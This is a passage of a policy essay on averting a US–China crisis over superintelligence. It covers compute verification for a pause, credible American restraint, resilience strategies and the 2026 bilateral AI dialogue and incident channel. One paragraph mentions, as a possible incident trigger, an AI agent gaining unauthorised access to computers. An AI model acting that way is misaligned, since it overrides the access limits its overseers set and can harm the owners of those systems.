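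This also suggests a reply to their argument, which is that a pause does not have to separate military from civilian AI if it applies to both. Inspectors then have to establish how much computing power a site is using and for what kind of work, but not who will benefit. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this for training runs. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. Companies would keep enough records of each training run to show an inspector later how it had produced those weights, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a large secret stock. The design is meant to keep the model and its data confidential.

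*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, since any single method could fail. The layers use security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and people, including whistleblowers. If each layer had a 40% chance of catching a violation, six independent layers would catch it 95% of the time and three would catch it 78% of the time. The chance would be lower if a violator could evade several layers in the same way, such as by using an undeclared data centre.

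These replies weaken the claim that inspection must either miss cheating or give away secrets, but they don't yet provide a working system. Baker and colleagues say much of the technology still has to be built and tested against determined opponents. Governments would also have to trust the devices. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chips, so Beijing would be very unlikely to accept an American-made monitor during a crisis. A jointly designed device would be more acceptable, but rival governments would need years to agree on one.

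For the next few years, Vaynman and Volpe are probably right to doubt detailed rules on what AI may do. A crude temporary shutdown, with inspectors at the entrances to large data centres, is more feasible, provided both governments can bear the losses and believe they know where those data centres are.

### Credible restraint

A state that can't prove it has stopped can still try to convince its rival that it won't abuse a lead. Under a strategy Patell and Guest call restraint, the United States would pledge not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. They argue that this would serve American interests and not just be a concession, since a war with a near-equal would do America great harm even if it won. During the Cold War, Washington sometimes shaped its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a war.

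A US promise of restraint is hard to make credible. Patell and Guest identify two problems that make the ordinary commitment problem worse. The first, which they call the power-shift problem, is that a promise made today has to hold in a future in which the United States is much stronger, and penalties that seem severe now may seem trivial then. If AI made the economy grow enormously, a president could easily afford to forfeit a sum that would be painful today. Concern for her reputation may not restrain her either, because voters might not punish her for breaking a promise to an adversary if they gained from it. An aggressive government could therefore make the same promises as a restrained one and break them once it had the advantage.

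The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions change, whereas theories of signalling usually assume that it has a fixed "type", such as aggressive or restrained. Governments lose elections, and leaders may become more ambitious as they become able to do more.

With the earlier numbers, American restraint can prevent a Chinese attack, but a possible change of government in the United States can undo that effect. Suppose a Chinese leader is 75% sure that AI can be decisive, 75% sure that the United States will build such AI and 75% sure that it would abuse its power. She puts the combined danger at 42%, above the 37% at which she attacks. If American restraint lowers only the last figure to 60%, the danger falls to 34% and she waits. But if she also sees a 30% chance that a later American government will take over in time to use the advantage, and thinks that government would be 90% likely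 to abuse it, the danger rises to 39% and she attacks.

Patell and Guest consider two kinds of remedy, costly signals and foreclosure guarantees. Costly signals require a government to make a sacrifice when it gives a promise or suffer a penalty if it breaks one. A signal that conveys only current intentions is weak, because an aggressive government would accept the sacrifice if it expected to dominate the world later. Penalties that change what the United States would want to do later are more promising, but they would have to be very large. Foreclosure guarantees make the abuse difficult or impossible.

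Possible measures include diplomacy, rules on who may use powerful systems and how, limits on war powers, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for model behavior. More speculative proposals would put assets in escrow or make capabilities degrade automatically. A president could make a public pledge in an afternoon, but new laws and technical limits would take far longer than a 12-week crisis.

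Reassuring China is easier if it expects the American lead to be temporary, because American restraint then has to remain believable only until China catches up.

### Resilience and its conflict with openness

In Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack on an AI programme into three approaches:

- *Protect and preempt* makes an attack less likely to succeed. Governments can defend, harden, hide or duplicate their facilities, or strike the rival's weapons before it can use them.
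- *Threaten and respond* makes an attack too costly through the prospect of retaliation.
- *Reassure and reward* makes peace more attractive, for example through openness or shared technology.

Protection doesn't depend on anyone believing a promise or threat, but a government has to pay for it in advance. Partial protection may be useless if the attacker can choose a weaker target. A rival may also try cheap attacks, such as hacking, even when they are unlikely to succeed. Threats cost less up front. They are credible against a large missile strike but less so against small acts of sabotage, particularly if the saboteur expects to stay anonymous. Rewards work best when they last only as long as the rival behaves well.

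The approaches can also undermine one another. Mueller points out that a country can't maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that might reassure its rival, and that sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious but also better at attacking. He favours measures that help with one aim and do little harm to the others, above all resilience and the ability to identify attackers.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy also centers on resilience and counters to AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. In the bargaining model, the strategy reduces what a leader expects to lose by waiting, even if she does not know how close the rival is. But the counters would have to exist before the crisis, and some could look threatening to the other side.

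Mazarr proposes a similar programme, Resilient Equilibrium, that adds diplomacy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress and would show restraint in using new capabilities. Washington would also gather better intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare the whole of society for AI-driven attacks and accidents. Mazarr regards the promises as a baseline for further confidence-building and does not think they would be enough on their own.

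The promise has a modest precedent. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, including in years when their armies fought. Nobody inspects the sites to check the lists, but the agreement gives each government an official record of what the other considers off limits.

Mazarr is confident because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment will prompt an attack. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed somewhat weakens that view but doesn't refute it. Resilience would be useful even if he is wrong. His advice to hide and disperse AI facilities is harder to combine with an emergency pause, since inspectors need to know where the facilities are. A government could avoid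 most of this problem by relying on stronger network defences, spare power supplies and duplicate sites that it is willing to declare.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but not about pausing it. In September 2026, they held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. American and Chinese officials had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, without lasting results.

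On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a separate "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but China's foreign ministry still called it an AI dialogue (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Three days after the announcement, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should remain the main forum for governing AI, though China was willing to keep talking to Washington (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026).

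The announcement gave no date for opening the channel. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, it also did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's.

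Triolo added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, as well as technical staff to handle the reports. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks. In the first hours of a crisis, the victim may not know which it is facing, so the channel would be most useful if officials could call before they were sure.

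Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, Trump said both leaders thought minimal safeguards were a good thing, but they had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability" (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

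VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement on human involvement in military decisions that Bessent announced after the meeting. Biden and Xi had put a narrower understanding in writing in November 2024, when they agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The rivalry over chips also continued. On 16 November, two days before Trump arrived, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

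United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue. Regular meetings would be useful even if they produced no treaty. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. Officials who already know one another could reach the right person faster and better judge whether to believe a denial.

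The planned channel is for incidents, but an intelligence explosion might begin with research going well. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that a test does not look like an attack. A comparable agreement on AI might cover the start of very large training runs, or the point at which a laboratory hands most of its research to AI. Neither government has publicly proposed one in the dialogue.
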